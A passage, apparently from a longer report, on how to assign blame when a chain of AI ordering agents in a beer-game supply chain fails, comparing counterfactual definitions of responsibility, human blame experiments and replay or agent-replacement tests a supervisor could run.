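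Strictly, the definition applies to a single action, which in this chain means one week's order. Applying it to the earlier single-stage example, in which an agent that ignores its supply line ends up with 20 cases instead of 12, shows how arbitrary the result can be. Suppose a supervisor replaces one of that agent's orders with what an agent that counts everything would have ordered, then lets the original agent continue.

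| Week of the correction | Original order | Corrected order | Highest stock afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 14 | 20 |
| 2 | 12 | 13 | 20.5 |
| 3 | 14 | 11 | 18.5 |
| 4 | 13 | 8 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 5.5 | 17 |

The agent used the same faulty rule every week, but which order is responsible depends on the definition of failure. If failure means more than 19 cases in stock, the week 3 order is responsible. If it means more than 16, the week 4 order is responsible, and if it means more than 14, no order is.

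Zhang and colleagues' formal definition also allows later actions to be corrected. But if every later order is right, fixing the first wrong one will normally prevent the failure, so the blame falls on whoever made the first mistake.

Chen and colleagues use a different definition, the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it. Chen and colleagues hold the checker responsible, whereas under the Who&When definition the agent that invented the fact would normally be responsible. Two investigators using different definitions could therefore agree on everything that happened and still blame different agents.

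One alternative is to give each agent a degree of responsibility, as Du and Chen (2026) do in *Audita*. In the simplest cases, if preventing the failure requires correcting two agents, each gets ½. All four agents in the ordering chain would get ½ under the stricter definition of failure. These degrees needn't add up to 1 because they are not shares. This method describes the chain more fairly, but it doesn't help a supervisor decide which agent to fix first.

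Du and Chen applied their method to teams in which several agents solved school maths problems and another combined their answers. In 138 of 145 failures, they found a solver and the combining agent jointly responsible. That result depends heavily on what they expected of the combining agent. When they changed only the standard of duty, their verdict on who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases.

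They also asked language models who was to blame for simulated robot accidents that nobody had caused. The models named a culprit every time, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. Newer models may do better than the open ones in this experiment, but a supervisor who asks a model which agent is to blame should expect it to name one even when none is.

### Whom do people blame?

Experiments on blame measure whom people hold responsible, not whether they can find the cause. In four studies with 1,801 participants, *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that people assigned more responsibility to a human who worked with an AI than to one who worked with another human, even when they imagined themselves as the human working with the AI.

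People also tend to see whoever carries out an act as more of a cause. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) swapped the roles of a person and an AI in a story about hacking bank accounts, and its results fit earlier findings of this tendency. In an ordering chain, this could draw attention to the agent that placed the largest order, often the factory's agent, even if the swing in orders began elsewhere.

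Studies of driving disagree about whether people blame machines more than humans. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), Awad and colleagues found that people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both drivers erred, while Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more in every situation they tested.

None of these experiments asked people to divide blame among several AI agents. The responsibility study gave participants an ambiguous mistake with no cause to find, so it can't show whether they would correctly diagnose a failure in a real chain. If its result applies to chains of agents, a supervisor who changed one order could get much of the blame for a glut that the agents would have produced anyway. But people may accept responsibility more easily for an imaginary mistake than for real costs like those in the beer game.

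### What could a supervisor test?

A supervisor can avoid much of the argument about blame by changing part of the system and running it again. *CARE* (2026), a system for improving customer-service agents, does this where it can, varying the model, its instructions and its tools separately. If this doesn't isolate the cause, it labels the failure "multi-cause or unknown", which seems a sensible option for any investigator.

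Rerunning a task doesn't always show which agent caused the failure. Ma and colleagues edited the plan or instructions at a suspected point of failure and let the agents continue. The edits rescued 18% to 28% of failed general-knowledge tasks and 49% of failed maths tasks. On the general-knowledge tasks, the reruns confirmed or refuted only 30% to 60% of the researchers' suspicions. Several different edits could each rescue the same task, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the edited step was the only cause.

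In an ordering chain, a supervisor could start by replaying the episode with constant customer demand. If orders keep swinging, changes in demand can't be sustaining the swings, which rules out the players' favourite explanation. If orders stay steady, the agents may still amplify changes in demand. The four agents in the example above would order a steady 8 cases a week if customers bought 8 and the chain started in balance, but they nearly double the size of a 21-week wave in demand. So the supervisor should also replay the episode with a small, known change in demand. Neither replay can show which agent is responsible.

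To find out which agent caused a joint failure, the supervisor could replace one agent at a time with a pass-through policy. In the example, this reduces the factory's swing from 5.8 cases to 4.9, whichever agent is replaced. Equal improvements suggest a shared habit, while a much larger improvement at one stage suggests a problem with that agent or with how it interacts with its neighbours. Four agents give only 16 combinations of originals and replacements, so the supervisor could try them all and find failures that can be fixed only by replacing two agents together.

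A pass-through policy never rebuilds lost stock, so the supervisor should compare backlogs and costs as well as orders. Replacing the original agent with this policy also can't show why the agent amplified demand. To test directly whether the agent neglects the supply line, the supervisor could change only the amount on order in its prompt, as in the paired test described earlier.

Both kinds of replay need to be repeated. Comparing identical runs first would show how much the results vary when nothing has been changed. If costs varied as much as Long and colleagues found with GPT-5 mini, then with 30 runs before a replacement and 30 after, a fall in average cost of less than about 23% could easily be chance. With 120 runs of each, that threshold would be about 11%.

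Exact replays would avoid this problem, but they are hard to arrange. Du and Chen had to fix both the models and the random seeds, and run the replays one at a time, because processing several at once changes how the computer rounds its calculations. A supervisor using a model hosted by another company usually has to rely on averages.

These replays also require control of the whole chain, or a good simulation of it. A firm that runs only the wholesaler's agent can't rerun its customers' and suppliers' agents. It can replay its own agent against their past orders and deliveries, but those records won't change when the wholesaler orders differently. The replay therefore leaves out the feedback that may have caused the failure.
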